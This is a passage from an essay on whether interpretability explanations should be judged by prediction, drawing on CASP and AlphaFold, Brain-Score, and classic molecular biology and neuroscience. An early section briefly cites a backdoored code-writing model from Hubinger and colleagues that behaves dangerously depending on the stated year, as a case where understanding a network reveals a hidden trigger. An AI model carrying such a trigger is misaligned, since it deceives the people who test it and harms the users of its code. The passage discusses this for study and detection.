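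Douglas's demand seems right for interpretability. It would rule out an account of a network that could fit any result, while still allowing for discoveries that don't improve any benchmark score.

### Why not just run the network?

One objection to judging explanations by how well they predict is that nobody needs an explanation to predict what a network will do. We can run the network on the input and look at the output. Apart from deliberate randomness, this method is always right, so a human-readable account that is right 95% of the time is a worse predictor. By this standard, explanations seem bound to do worse than running the network.

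Running the network is enough for many purposes. For example, a company that knows which questions its customers ask can try those questions before release. But a run shows only what one network does with one input, and people often need to know more than that.

People testing a model need to know which inputs to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, prompts that are twenty pieces long. No number of prompts giving the year as 2023 would have exposed the danger in the code-writing model that Hubinger and his colleagues built, but someone who understood how the model used the date would have known to change the year and could have confirmed the danger with a single run.

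Researchers can learn the effect of removing one component by removing it and running the model, so they don't need an explanation for that. Combinations are harder to test exhaustively. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads and about 166 million sets of three, and when one head is removed, others may compensate. An explanation that identifies which heads can replace each other reduces the search to a few cases. Explanations are even more useful when the intervention is a long and expensive round of further training.

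Nobody can run a network that hasn't been trained yet. Scaling laws can forecast a new model's overall error, but not which mistakes it will make. The bracket discovery has been modestly useful for predicting such mistakes, because the long lists that confused the sparse model also confused ordinary models of similar ability. If a claim about one network carries over to others, people have learned something they could not have learned by running the first network again.

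Researchers also run the network to check all these predictions, which takes very little time. They can test a prediction about how a model will end a list in seconds, whereas astronomers had to wait 53 years for the comet whose return Halley predicted in 1705.

### Systems with no compact explanation

All this assumes that there is an explanation to find. Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, argues that science no longer needs simple theories to progress. Newton could predict a planet's orbit without following its atoms because the fine detail averages out at that scale. Physicists call this *scale separation*. Proteins lack it, because a protein's shape depends on atoms, bonds and the surrounding liquid all at once, at roughly the same scale. Winsberg sees no tidy set of laws that leads from a protein's chemical sequence to its shape, and the machine-learning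 system AlphaFold predicts shapes without one.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also think that years of interpretability research have produced little of practical use. If they are right, the full mechanistic explanations that some people are holding out for may not exist, and it would be fairer to judge the field by how well it predicts and controls models.

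However, a large system does not always need a long explanation. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, and Boyle's law relates its pressure to its volume in one line. The law works because pressure is an average over all the molecules. Some of what networks do may have a similarly simple description, and the single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request is a candidate. Other behaviour may depend on thousands of small rules of thumb, as the DeepMind team suspects. Researchers have to find out case by case. Failure to find a short explanation doesn't prove that there is none, because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary object.

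Hendrycks and Hiscott do not reject explanation altogether. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns that spread across many neurons. They disagree with people who study single neurons and small circuits about the right level of description, but any account at the higher level would still have to predict what happens when someone intervenes. Even when a model predicts well, people still have to decide what is worth predicting. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that humans generally supply a predictive model's problem, training data and measure of success.

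A system can also be too complicated to summarize because of what it stores, even if it uses that information in a simple way. A telephone directory is hard to shorten much without losing numbers, but one sentence is enough to explain how to use it. A language model has to store a huge number of separate facts, and some of its layers seem to work as the kind of memory that Geva and her co-workers described. If these facts account for much of the terabyte, the procedures that retrieve and combine them could be far smaller than Hendrycks and Hiscott fear. Nobody has yet measured how much of a large model is devoted to storing facts and how much to the procedures that use them.

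## What happened when two explanatory sciences adopted benchmarks

Structural biology and visual neuroscience both try to explain natural systems, and researchers in both fields have set up public rankings of predictive models. In structural biology, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins led to a result in 2020 that many people called the solution to a fifty-year-old problem. In visual neuroscience, a leaderboard for models of the brain led to a still unresolved dispute about what its scores mean.

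### How the protein contest works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. Laboratories can measure the shape, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but this is slow and expensive. Reading the sequence of amino acids is much easier, so biologists have long wanted to calculate the shape from the sequence.

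The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, tests methods for predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. It has taken place every two years since 1994, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. The organisers look for structures that laboratories are about to determine, or have determined but not yet released, and give entrants only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to return a predicted structure, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing who made which prediction. Nobody can tune a method to the answers, because they are not public when the entries come in. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* that 97 groups submitted more than 67,000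 predictions in the 2020 round.

The main score is the GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A computer program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and looks at one carbon atom in each amino acid. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, the score averages the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre):

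$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

The four cutoffs keep one bad region from ruining the score of an otherwise good prediction. Suppose a method places 190 of 200 atoms exactly right and the other ten 30 ångströms from their true positions. The prediction's GDT_TS is 95. Its root-mean-square error, the more familiar measure, is $\sqrt{(10/200)\times 30^2}$, or about 6.7 ångströms, the same as for a prediction in which every atom is 6.7 ångströms out of place. The second prediction has a GDT_TS of only 25, because all its atoms are within 8 ångströms but none is within 4.

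The overall fold is usually correct when the score is above about 50. Even a perfect method is very unlikely to score 100, because the measured structures contain errors. The organisers expected the practical limit to be around 90.

### From slow progress to AlphaFold 2

The contest recorded long periods of failure as well as success. In one category, entrants predicted which pairs of amino acids far apart along the chain touch in the folded protein. From 2000 to 2014 accuracy stayed at around 20%, although the amount of relevant sequence data grew enormously. Better statistical methods raised accuracy to just under 50% in 2016, and deep learning raised it to about 70% in 2018.

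Better contact predictions led to better structures. For the hardest proteins, which do not resemble any known structure, the best models' average GDT_TS rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, according to CASP. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known structures and sequences. That year, the trend line for the best models fell only from about 95 for the easiest proteins to about 85 for the hardest. About two thirds of the 96 targets scored above 90, and another group did better than AlphaFold 2 on only four.

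In 2008 the organisers added a category for refining rough models, assuming that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physical forces between atoms. In 2020 no refined model came close to the accuracy of the models AlphaFold 2 produced directly, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the assumption was apparently wrong.

At such high scores, the assessors could no longer assume that a mismatch was a prediction error. In seven proteins, they examined 105 amino acids where the best models disagreed with the crystal structure. Sixty-four were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their usual position. For these amino acids, the models may be closer to the protein's shape in a living cell. In another case, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the published structure did.

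Laboratories also used the predictions to finish their own work. X-ray data from a crystal are incomplete, but researchers can interpret them by starting from a good guess at the molecule's shape. Using models from the contest as the guess, they solved three difficult structures that summer and autumn, and derived a fourth from a blurry electron-microscope image. A poor guess would have been of little use, so these successes are evidence, independent of the GDT_TS, that the models were accurate.

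### Which folding problem?

Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the problem of computing structure from sequence solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that entrants in 2024 missed no folds for single compact units of protein. Many proteins work in groups, called complexes, whose shapes are harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that methods improved greatly in 2022, but even the leading groups in 2024 predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. The next round's prediction season ended on 11 September 2026, and CASP (2026) expects to publish the results in late November.

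Some scientists object to the word "solved" even for single proteins. One objection is that AlphaFold 2 normally compares a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives, which a folding chain cannot do. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that in 2020 accuracy on the hardest targets no longer fell when fewer relatives were available. DeepMind's larger test found that accuracy did depend somewhat on the number of relatives when there were fewer than about 30, though some predictions from a single sequence were still very accurate.

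The other objection is that "protein folding" means the process by which a chain reaches its shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts only the final shape. A 1968 paper argued that chains must follow specific pathways, because they have too many possible shapes to search at random. If each of 100 links could take three positions, the chain would have $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, shapes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider the argument fallacious. A chain loses energy as it folds, which guides it towards its final shape, and many designed proteins fold well even though biologists didn't plan a pathway for them. This is a good reason to think a method can predict structures without modelling the pathway. But anyone who wants to know which parts of a chain fold first still needs another method.

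The predictions also do not show which physical considerations the network relies on. Some proteins in the 2020 round contain a zinc atom or a heme, which is an iron-containing group. AlphaFold 2 accurately modelled the parts of these proteins around the zinc and hemes, even though its calculation included neither. A calculation of the physical forces would need to include them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues infer that the network has generalized far beyond the structures it was trained on, but has not learned a force field in the usual sense.

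### Knowledge without an explanation

By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million structures, and scientists routinely use them without testing them first. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a philosophy paper about this practice, argues that one of three plausible claims must be false:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
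- Scientific knowledge cannot be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows it or has any way of reaching it.

If AlphaFold's predictions are knowledge, the second claim requires a known principle behind them. No person knows that principle, so science would have to know it without any human knowing it. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* accepts this consequence and gives up the third claim. It relies on Alexander Bird's view that science as a whole can know things that are not in any scientist's mind.

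The second claim looks easier to give up. The paper defends it by comparing predictions to lottery tickets. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that their own ticket will lose, and similarly, a good track record would not give us knowledge of any one protein. However, AlphaFold 2 also estimates the error at each position in each structure, and in the 2020 contest those estimates scored 0.91 out of a possible 1. A prediction is therefore more like a reading from an instrument with a known margin of error than a lottery ticket. People accept such readings as knowledge even when they can't explain how the instrument works, although someone else usually can.

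If understanding folding requires people to grasp what a protein's shape depends on, then knowing 200 million shapes does not amount to understanding it, whichever claim is false. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* reports that the new structures have not led anyone to a general principle of folding.

Predicted structures have been more useful for explaining what proteins do. In *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, the scientists who determined the structures for the 2024 contest judged several predicted complexes accurate enough for meaningful biological interpretation. They also found that modelling how antibodies attach to their targets is becoming more feasible, though some cases remain difficult.

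Researchers have also experimented on AlphaFold itself to find out what it learned. Amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution, so related sequences contain clues about a protein's shape. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* describes a test in which the network, without these clues, had to judge candidate structures made by other programs. It outperformed every method in the 2020 contest for this task. This test suggests, as the contest scores alone could not, that the network has learned something general about which shapes suit a sequence, besides how to read evolutionary clues.

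### How Brain-Score ranks models of vision

Neuroscientists face a similar gap between prediction and explanation when they use neural networks as models of the brain. In humans and other primates, signals from the eye pass through a series of brain areas that ends in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognizing objects. Networks trained to label photographs also process images in stages, and their activations predicted the activity of neurons in these areas better than earlier models did.

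Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and co-workers introduced in 2018, turns this finding into a leaderboard. Monkeys and a network see the same images. For each recorded neuron $j$, researchers use some of the images to find the weights $w_{jk}$ with which the network's activations $a_k$ best reproduce the neuron's response:

$$\hat r_j(x) = b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\, a_k(x).$$

They then predict the neuron's response to the remaining images and measure how much of its variation the prediction accounts for. Neurons are noisy, so no model can predict them perfectly. If only 80% of a neuron's variation were repeatable, a network that accounted for 40% would be halfway to this "noise ceiling". Brain-Score averages such results over several datasets and brain areas, along with tests of whether the network makes the same mistakes as people and monkeys.

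Its creators say the result measures how similar a network is "to the brain's mechanisms" for recognizing objects. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They point out that a digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two work in entirely different ways.

They also object to the averaging. One of Brain-Score's behavioural datasets came from a study that had altered images in 17 ways to test specific hypotheses, for instance by removing texture and keeping only edges. Brain-Score averages over the alterations, so its score doesn't show which ones impair a network's performance but not a person's. The neural data were also limited. The IT ranking rested on five studies with a total of three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, models'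 scores on the two available datasets correlated at only 0.42. One network ranked in the top ten on one dataset and below 110th on the other.

### Two experiments on shared mechanism

To test whether a network can match the brain for the wrong reasons, Marin Dujmović and other members of Bowers's group added a small patch of pixels to photographs of objects. The position of the patch indicated the object's category, and the network learned to use it. The researchers then compared the network with recordings from monkey IT using *representational similarity analysis*, which measures whether the same pairs of images produce similar activity in two systems. For example, a cat and a dog might produce similar activity in both, and a cat and a car very different activity.

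The outcome depended on where the patches were. When categories that drew similar responses from the monkeys' neurons had patches close together, the network that relied on patches matched IT about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. A network can therefore match the brain well on this measure while using a cue that the monkeys never saw. The experimenters had to arrange the patches deliberately, so the result doesn't show that leading networks succeed in the same way. Bowers and colleagues also report unpublished results in which patches raised scores on Brain-Score's own regression measure.

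In another experiment, Malhotra and co-workers gave neural networks a task that people had done in a 1996 study. The people had learned to recognize figures made of connected lines and then saw two kinds of altered figure. In one kind, a single line had moved, for example from above its neighbour to below it. In the other, two lines had moved without changing any such relation, although this altered more pixels. People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely the first. The networks mistook both kinds for the original, even after training on such relations. They therefore missed a distinction that people rely on, and an average score over ordinary photographs would not have revealed this.

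### When every model fits

If a good fit to brain data showed that a network works like the brain, networks with very different designs should differ in how well they fit. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks with brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 images. The networks ranged from 8 to 201 layers and from 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. The researchers adjusted the importance of each network's features to fit the brain data, then tested the network on other images and other people.

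All nine networks predicted activity in human inferior temporal cortex about equally well, regardless of how accurately they labelled photographs. The weakest network left the correct label out of its top five guesses in 20.9% of cases, compared with 4.9% for the strongest. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variation than untrained ones. Adjusting the features had a larger effect, improving the match by 124%.

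Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' shared structure, a deep series of filters that each process a small area, seems more important than their differences. This is a real, if general, finding about the brain, and it came from comparing predictions. But if nine designs fit equally well, researchers cannot use a leaderboard to tell which design is closest to the brain's.

In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) then tested what Brain-Score's IT predictions depend on. One Brain-Score dataset contains 3,200 pictures of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The researchers fitted four networks to most of this data in the standard way and held out 168 pairs of images. In the control condition, the network received the same picture the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, it received a picture of the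 same object from the same angle on a different background. Swapping the backgrounds reduced the share of neural variation that the networks explained by more than half, though it should have made little difference if the predictions rested on the objects.

This is strong evidence that the score doesn't measure object recognition alone, but weaker evidence that the networks differ from the brain. Neurons in IT may respond to backgrounds too, in which case even a perfect copy of the monkey's brain would predict their responses less well after seeing the wrong background. To settle that, researchers would have to change the background for the monkey and the network separately and compare how much each responds.

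### The case for a common test

James DiCarlo, whose laboratory collected some of the data, answered the 2022 criticism with Schrimpf and others in *Let's move forward* (DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, 2023). They argue that understanding human vision requires a common way of evaluating models and a model that can take in actual images. They accuse Bowers's group of disputing the leading models without offering better ones, and of favouring a separate model for each phenomenon. To address Brain-Score's gaps, they propose adding more tests.

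The worry about fragmentation is reasonable. Psychologists have models of how people combine the parts of an object, and of why surrounding shapes can make a letter hard to read, but many of these models cannot process a photograph. Without a shared test, each model can succeed on the phenomenon its inventors chose.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, reply that they never opposed open comparison and are building their own public set of tests, called MindSet, from controlled psychological experiments. They name older models that explain how people use the relations between parts, and see no reason to exclude these models for working only on line drawings. Their main complaint is that DiCarlo and colleagues did not address the possibility that networks predict brain activity from the wrong features. They welcome Brain-Score's plan to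 include a controlled study of how people use the arrangement of an object's parts, but insist that researchers should then ask whether a model responds to each manipulation as people do, instead of adding another score to the average.

*Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, 2023) takes a middle position. They agree that some claims for neural networks were exaggerated and that machine learning researchers tend to chase benchmark numbers without trying to understand them. But they think a model of vision needs to predict as well as explain, and that a model which can process any image is easier to prove wrong, because researchers can test it on images its designers never considered. They also warn against treating today's failures as permanent. Early networks identified objects mainly by texture, so they classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant,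 whereas some newer ones rely on shape about as much as people do. Controlled experiments had identified the texture problem, which a low average score would not have revealed, and this gave researchers something specific to fix.

By 2026 the two camps had moved closer in method, though perhaps not in what they reward. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discussed the dispute in a blog post, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. She argues that agreement with data supports a claim only if the test could have exposed the claim as false. In a comment on the post, Bowers said a recent Brain-Score competition was some progress because it had invited researchers to build tests that make models fail. But he said leading machine learning conferences had rejected the MindSet paper three times, with one reviewer objecting that it was unclear how the results would help improve the models.

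Bowers also described a dispute over Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychological experiments. It predicted held-out data better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. When his group changed the materials, Centaur often recalled 256 digits correctly, while people recall about seven, and it produced a reaction time of one millisecond when asked to. According to Bowers, the journal that had published Centaur declined his critique, partly because the model's creators had acknowledged that it was not a theory. If Centaur is not a theory, its predictive record should not count as support for a theory of the mind. Bowers gives only his side of the rejections, and a few cases cannot show how common such decisions are.

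### Why people trusted one score more than the other

CASP directly measures what its entrants are trying to predict, which is a protein's structure. If AlphaFold 2 places every atom correctly, it has found the structure, regardless of how it did so. Brain-Score accurately measures how well a network predicts neural responses, but the dispute is about construct validity, or whether a high score shows that the network works like the brain. That conclusion assumes that a network with a different mechanism would not predict the responses as well. The patch experiment and the nine equally successful networks both count against that assumption.

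CASP's design removed other reasons for doubt. In 2020 its proteins came from 39 experimental groups in 15 countries, so no single laboratory's habits could decide the ranking. Entrants also had to submit finished structures, whereas Brain-Score researchers fit each network to the neural data before scoring it. That makes it harder to tell how much of the match comes from the network itself and how much from the fitting.

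Even so, one of CASP's scores was misleading, despite the contest's careful organisation. One category ranks methods for picking the most accurate of many candidate structures. The best methods usually chose a structure within about ten GDT_TS points of the best one available, which seemed good enough to be useful. In 2020 the community applied such methods to ten proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19, whose structures nobody knew, and the methods disagreed about which candidates were best. When experimenters later determined two of the structures, AlphaFold's models turned out to be by far the most accurate, but only one method had ranked one of them first, and for only one of the proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that methods looking for agreement among the candidates had rejected AlphaFold's models because they were so unlike the rest. The organisers discovered the fault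 only because people used the methods outside the contest and experiments later revealed the correct structures.

Visual neuroscientists have no equivalent experiment that reveals the brain's mechanism and shows whether each model is right or wrong. They can still test a proposed mechanism by changing one thing at a time, such as the background of a picture or the position of a line, and checking whether the model and the brain respond alike. A leaderboard could include many such tests, as long as it reported them separately. Structural biologists would face much the same problem if they used GDT_TS to rank theories of how proteins fold, because a method can predict the final shape without following the steps the chain takes to reach it.

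## How molecular biology and neuroscience accumulated knowledge

Most of molecular biology and neuroscience developed without benchmarks like CASP or Brain-Score. The history of the two fields suggests four signs that a field is accumulating knowledge: researchers make risky predictions that succeed, other people confirm and refine the mechanisms they propose, their concepts are useful for new problems, and many laboratories study the same organisms. A sign is informative only if a field could fail to show it, so we also need to know what the absence of each sign would look like.

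### Three ways to copy DNA

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two chains wound around each other, and that a cell copies it by separating the chains and building a new partner for each. They had no data to support this *semi-conservative* hypothesis. Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, doubted that such long chains could unwind without tangling. He suggested that they break at every half-turn and rejoin, which would make every chain a patchwork of old and new material (the *dispersive* hypothesis). On a third hypothesis, the *conservative* one, the old molecule stays whole and the cell makes an entirely new one.

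Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, told the hypotheses apart by density. They grew bacteria for 14 generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, then abruptly switched them to ordinary nitrogen, so old DNA was heavy and new DNA was light. They spun the DNA in a salt solution that becomes denser towards the far end of the tube. Each kind of DNA collects in a band where the solution matches its density. Heavy and light DNA differ in density by only 0.014 grams per cubic centimetre, but the bands were clearly separate.

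Each hypothesis implies a different pattern of bands:

| Hypothesis | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Semi-conservative | All halfway between | Half halfway, half light |
| Dispersive | All halfway between | All a quarter of the way from light to heavy |

After one generation, Meselson and Stahl saw only the halfway band, which ruled out conservative copying. After two, they saw equal amounts of halfway and light DNA, which ruled out dispersive copying. The halfway band lay 50 ± 2% of the way between the heavy and light bands. If copying is semi-conservative, the halfway share after $g$ generations is $2/2^g$, because the two chains of each original molecule survive while the number of molecules doubles every generation. The halfway band should therefore get fainter but stay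 in place, and it did not move in the about four generations they followed.

They also heated the DNA of intermediate density. It separated into a heavy piece and a light piece, each with about half the original molecular weight. Two patchwork chains would have had the same density. Delbrück, whose hypothesis this refuted, was elated and urged them to publish.

Meselson and Stahl (2019), in *How DNA Replicates*, recall an earlier run in which Meselson mixed up his tubes and combined two samples. He saw three bands of DNA, one heavy, one light and one halfway between, and took them for the predicted result. But if copying is semi-conservative, the last fully heavy DNA disappears before any fully light DNA forms, so a single sample can't contain all three. The hypothesis was precise enough to show that a result that seemed to confirm it was a mistake.

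In their 1958 paper, Meselson and Stahl claimed less than textbooks now do. They used the word "subunits" because they had not shown that each one was a single chain. Salmon DNA had kept its full molecular weight when heated in the same way, and they could not yet explain why.

A field lacks successful predictions if its rival hypotheses all allow the same results, or if researchers work out what a hypothesis implies only after seeing the data. If Meselson and Stahl had stopped looking at the bands after one generation, they could not have distinguished Watson and Crick's hypothesis from Delbrück's.

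### The speed of a nerve impulse

A nerve impulse travels along a nerve fibre as a brief reversal of the voltage across the fibre's membrane. In *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) studied it in the squid's giant nerve fibre, which is about half a millimetre thick. They used a *voltage clamp*, a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage while the experimenter measures the current. When they changed the voltage, the membrane let sodium ions through briefly and then, more slowly, potassium ions.

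The potassium conductance $g_K$, which measures how easily potassium gets through, had an odd time course. It rose after a delay but fell without one. Hodgkin and Huxley reproduced this with a variable $n$ between 0 and 1:

$$g_K = \bar g_K\, n^4, \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha(1-n) - \beta n,$$

where $\bar g_K$ is the largest possible conductance and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend only on the voltage. We can picture four particles that must all be in position before potassium can pass. If each is in position with probability $n$, all four are with probability $n^4$. When $n$ rises from 0 towards 1, the conductance follows $(1-e^{-t})^4$, with time measured in units of the process's own time constant. At $t = 0.1$ it has not reached even a ten-thousandth of its final value. On the way down it follows $e^{-4t}$, and by $t = 0.1$ it has already lost a third.

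They wrote similar equations for sodium and combined everything into one equation for the current across the membrane. From this they calculated how fast an impulse should travel along a particular fibre:

$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{K a}{2 R C}}.$$

Here $a$ is the fibre's radius, $R$ the electrical resistance of its contents and $C$ the capacitance of its membrane, all of which they had measured. They found $K$, which depends only on the membrane, by trial and error, since a wrong value makes the calculated voltage go to infinity. The predicted speed was 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the 21.2 measured in that fibre.

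Hodgkin and Huxley made other predictions from the same equations. They calculated a threshold of about 6 millivolts for setting off an impulse, against 8 in the experiment. They also reproduced a strange effect in which a nerve fires when an inward current stops. They did not adjust the equations to fit these results. All the constants for the changes in permeability came from voltage-clamp experiments, in which no impulse travels. By Elie Zahar's criterion, their predictions count as new, even though physiologists already knew how fast nerves conduct.

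One of Hodgkin and Huxley's calculated results was clearly wrong. Their model fibre exchanged too much potassium with its surroundings during each impulse, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

They also warned readers not to take the equations' good fit as evidence for the four particles. A fifth or sixth power of $n$ might have fitted the delay better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication. They wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the nerve's behaviour equally well. The same problem arose with the nine networks that predicted human brain activity equally well.

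### What lets the ions through

Hodgkin and Huxley had already given up one mechanism, in which a negatively charged carrier molecule moves sodium across the membrane. Once they knew how slowly the sodium current builds up, they expected such a carrier to produce a large outward current before the inward one, but they found no sign of it. They then reasoned that whatever controls the membrane's permeability must carry electric charge, since it responds to voltage, and so must produce a small current when it moves. They couldn't detect this current and estimated that it was at most a few per cent of the sodium current.

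Two groups recorded the gating current in 1973, about twenty years after Hodgkin and Huxley predicted it. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) reports that it was about 2% of the peak sodium current.

By then some physiologists believed that ions pass through *channels*, protein pores that open and close, but many others did not. At a meeting of the Biophysical Society in 1966, a session chairman told Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille that they could not use the word "channel". When they objected, he allowed it as long as it did not imply any mechanism.

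Several independent lines of evidence changed people's minds. A poison from certain fish blocked the sodium current and left the potassium current alone, while another chemical did the reverse, so the two ions probably had separate routes. Other researchers studied the noise in the current. Suppose a membrane has $N$ channels that open and close independently, each open with probability $p$ and passing a current $i$ when open. The total current then has mean $Npi$ and variance $Np(1-p)i^2$, so

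$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}} = i(1-p).$$

If few of the channels are open at a time, the ratio of the current's variance to its mean is close to the current through a single channel. Researchers could therefore estimate the conductance of one sodium channel before anyone had recorded from one. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann then isolated a tiny patch of membrane with a glass pipette and saw currents switch on and off in steps. Later direct measurements of the sodium channel were very close to the estimates from noise.

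In 1984 molecular biologists cloned the sodium channel and found segments with regularly spaced positive charges, which suggested how the channel senses voltage. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* notes that researchers crystallized the potassium channel in 1998, 46 years after Hodgkin and Huxley's paper.

Philosophers disagree about what Hodgkin and Huxley had explained by 1952. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, compares their equations to Ptolemy's astronomy because they gave excellent predictions without explaining why the membrane's permeability changes. He holds that the explanation came only when Hille and others worked out the membrane's ion channels. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, replies that this view misreads the 1952 paper and that the model is causal. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* holds that they deliberately left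 out molecular detail to explain the whole cell's behaviour as the product of many small events.

Hodgkin and Huxley's paper supports asking separately whether they explained the impulse and whether they explained the changes in permeability that produce it. Craver relies on the passage in which they disclaim the four particles, but in the next paragraph they say they do consider one point established, that fairly simple changes in permeability are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had fitted. So they claimed to explain the impulse, but not the permeability changes. Later researchers kept their explanation of the impulse and added an explanation of the permeability changes.

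Craver also notes that scientists often use *filler terms*, such as "encode" or "process", for steps they do not yet understand. These terms are harmless as placeholders for future work, but people who forget that they are placeholders have only an illusion of understanding. "Channel" was a filler term in 1966, but within about twenty years biologists could give a channel's chemical sequence. A field lacks refined mechanisms if its filler terms stay as vague as they were at first, or if teams propose their own mechanisms without testing, correcting or extending each other's.

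### The operon

Bacteria make the enzyme for digesting the sugar lactose only when lactose is available. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how this works. One gene makes a *repressor*, which attaches to a stretch of DNA called the *operator* and stops the cell from reading the enzyme genes next to it. When lactose enters the cell, the repressor detaches. Jacob and Monod called the operator and the genes it controls an *operon*.

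Their evidence came from mutant bacteria that make the enzyme all the time. Their account predicted two kinds of these mutants, which would respond differently to a second, intact copy of the relevant DNA, and both were found. If the repressor gene is broken, the intact copy supplies new repressor, which restores control throughout the cell. If the operator is broken, the intact copy doesn't restore control of the original enzyme genes, because the repressor still has nowhere to attach next to them.

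Jacob and Monod got some of the details wrong. They thought the repressor was probably RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, but in 1966 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it and found that it was a protein. They had also expected control to work by blocking genes. When Ellis Englesberg showed that a protein activates the genes bacteria use to digest another sugar, arabinose, many colleagues resisted the idea for years.

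The general idea that some genes exist to control others, through molecules that attach to particular places on the DNA, outlasted these mistakes. Biologists used it to explain how a virus can lie dormant inside a bacterium, and how cells with the same genes become nerve in one place and muscle in another. In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler used it to build a genetic circuit that doesn't exist in nature. They put three repressor genes, including the one for the lactose repressor, into bacteria so that each gene shut off the next in a loop, and the cells glowed and faded in a regular rhythm.

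Biologists also found the concept's limits by reusing it. Elephants rarely group their genes into operons, and their cells often control a gene from a distant stretch of DNA, although Monod liked to say that whatever was true of the bacterium *E. coli* was true of the elephant. Biologists dropped the parts of the concept that did not apply to other organisms.

In a field that doesn't reuse concepts, each paper introduces terms that only its authors keep using. A high citation count wouldn't show that a concept is being reused, because people can cite an idea without relying on it. Elowitz and Leibler relied on the concept of the repressor, because their engineered cells would not have oscillated if Jacob and Monod had been wrong about what a repressor does.

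### Phage, bacteria and a worm

Jacob and Monod, and Meselson and Stahl, all worked on *E. coli*. In the 1940s Delbrück had persuaded colleagues to concentrate on seven viruses that infect one strain of this bacterium. Before that, two laboratories with conflicting results could always suspect that their viruses differed.

A shared organism can still be the wrong one for a particular problem. Meselson and Stahl began with one of these viruses, T4, because Stahl had written his thesis on it and people around them at Caltech knew it well. The experiment failed, partly because T4's DNA molecules exchange pieces as they multiply, which mixes the old material with the new. They switched to T4's host, *E. coli*, and got sharp bands of DNA. They spent about two years getting the method right before running the decisive experiment, which took two days.

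In *What's so special about model organisms?* (2011), the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli argue that a species needs more than popularity to be a model organism. They reserve the term for species that researchers use to study many different processes, to understand the whole organism, and to produce results they expect to hold for a wide range of other species. Such a species also needs standard strains, collections that distribute them, shared databases and a community willing to share its results. Many animals lack these but are useful for one question, as the squid was for Hodgkin and Huxley because its nerve fibre is so thick. The squid had little of this infrastructure, yet the work on its nerve was as cumulative as any, so a common organism helps a field to accumulate knowledge but isn't strictly necessary.

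The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* meets all of Ankeny and Leonelli's conditions. Sydney Brenner chose it in the 1960s because it is small, transparent and quick to breed. It has only 302 nerve cells. In 1986 John White, Brenner and two co-workers published a map of the connections between these cells, including about 5,000 chemical synapses. They traced the connections through thousands of electron-microscope images.

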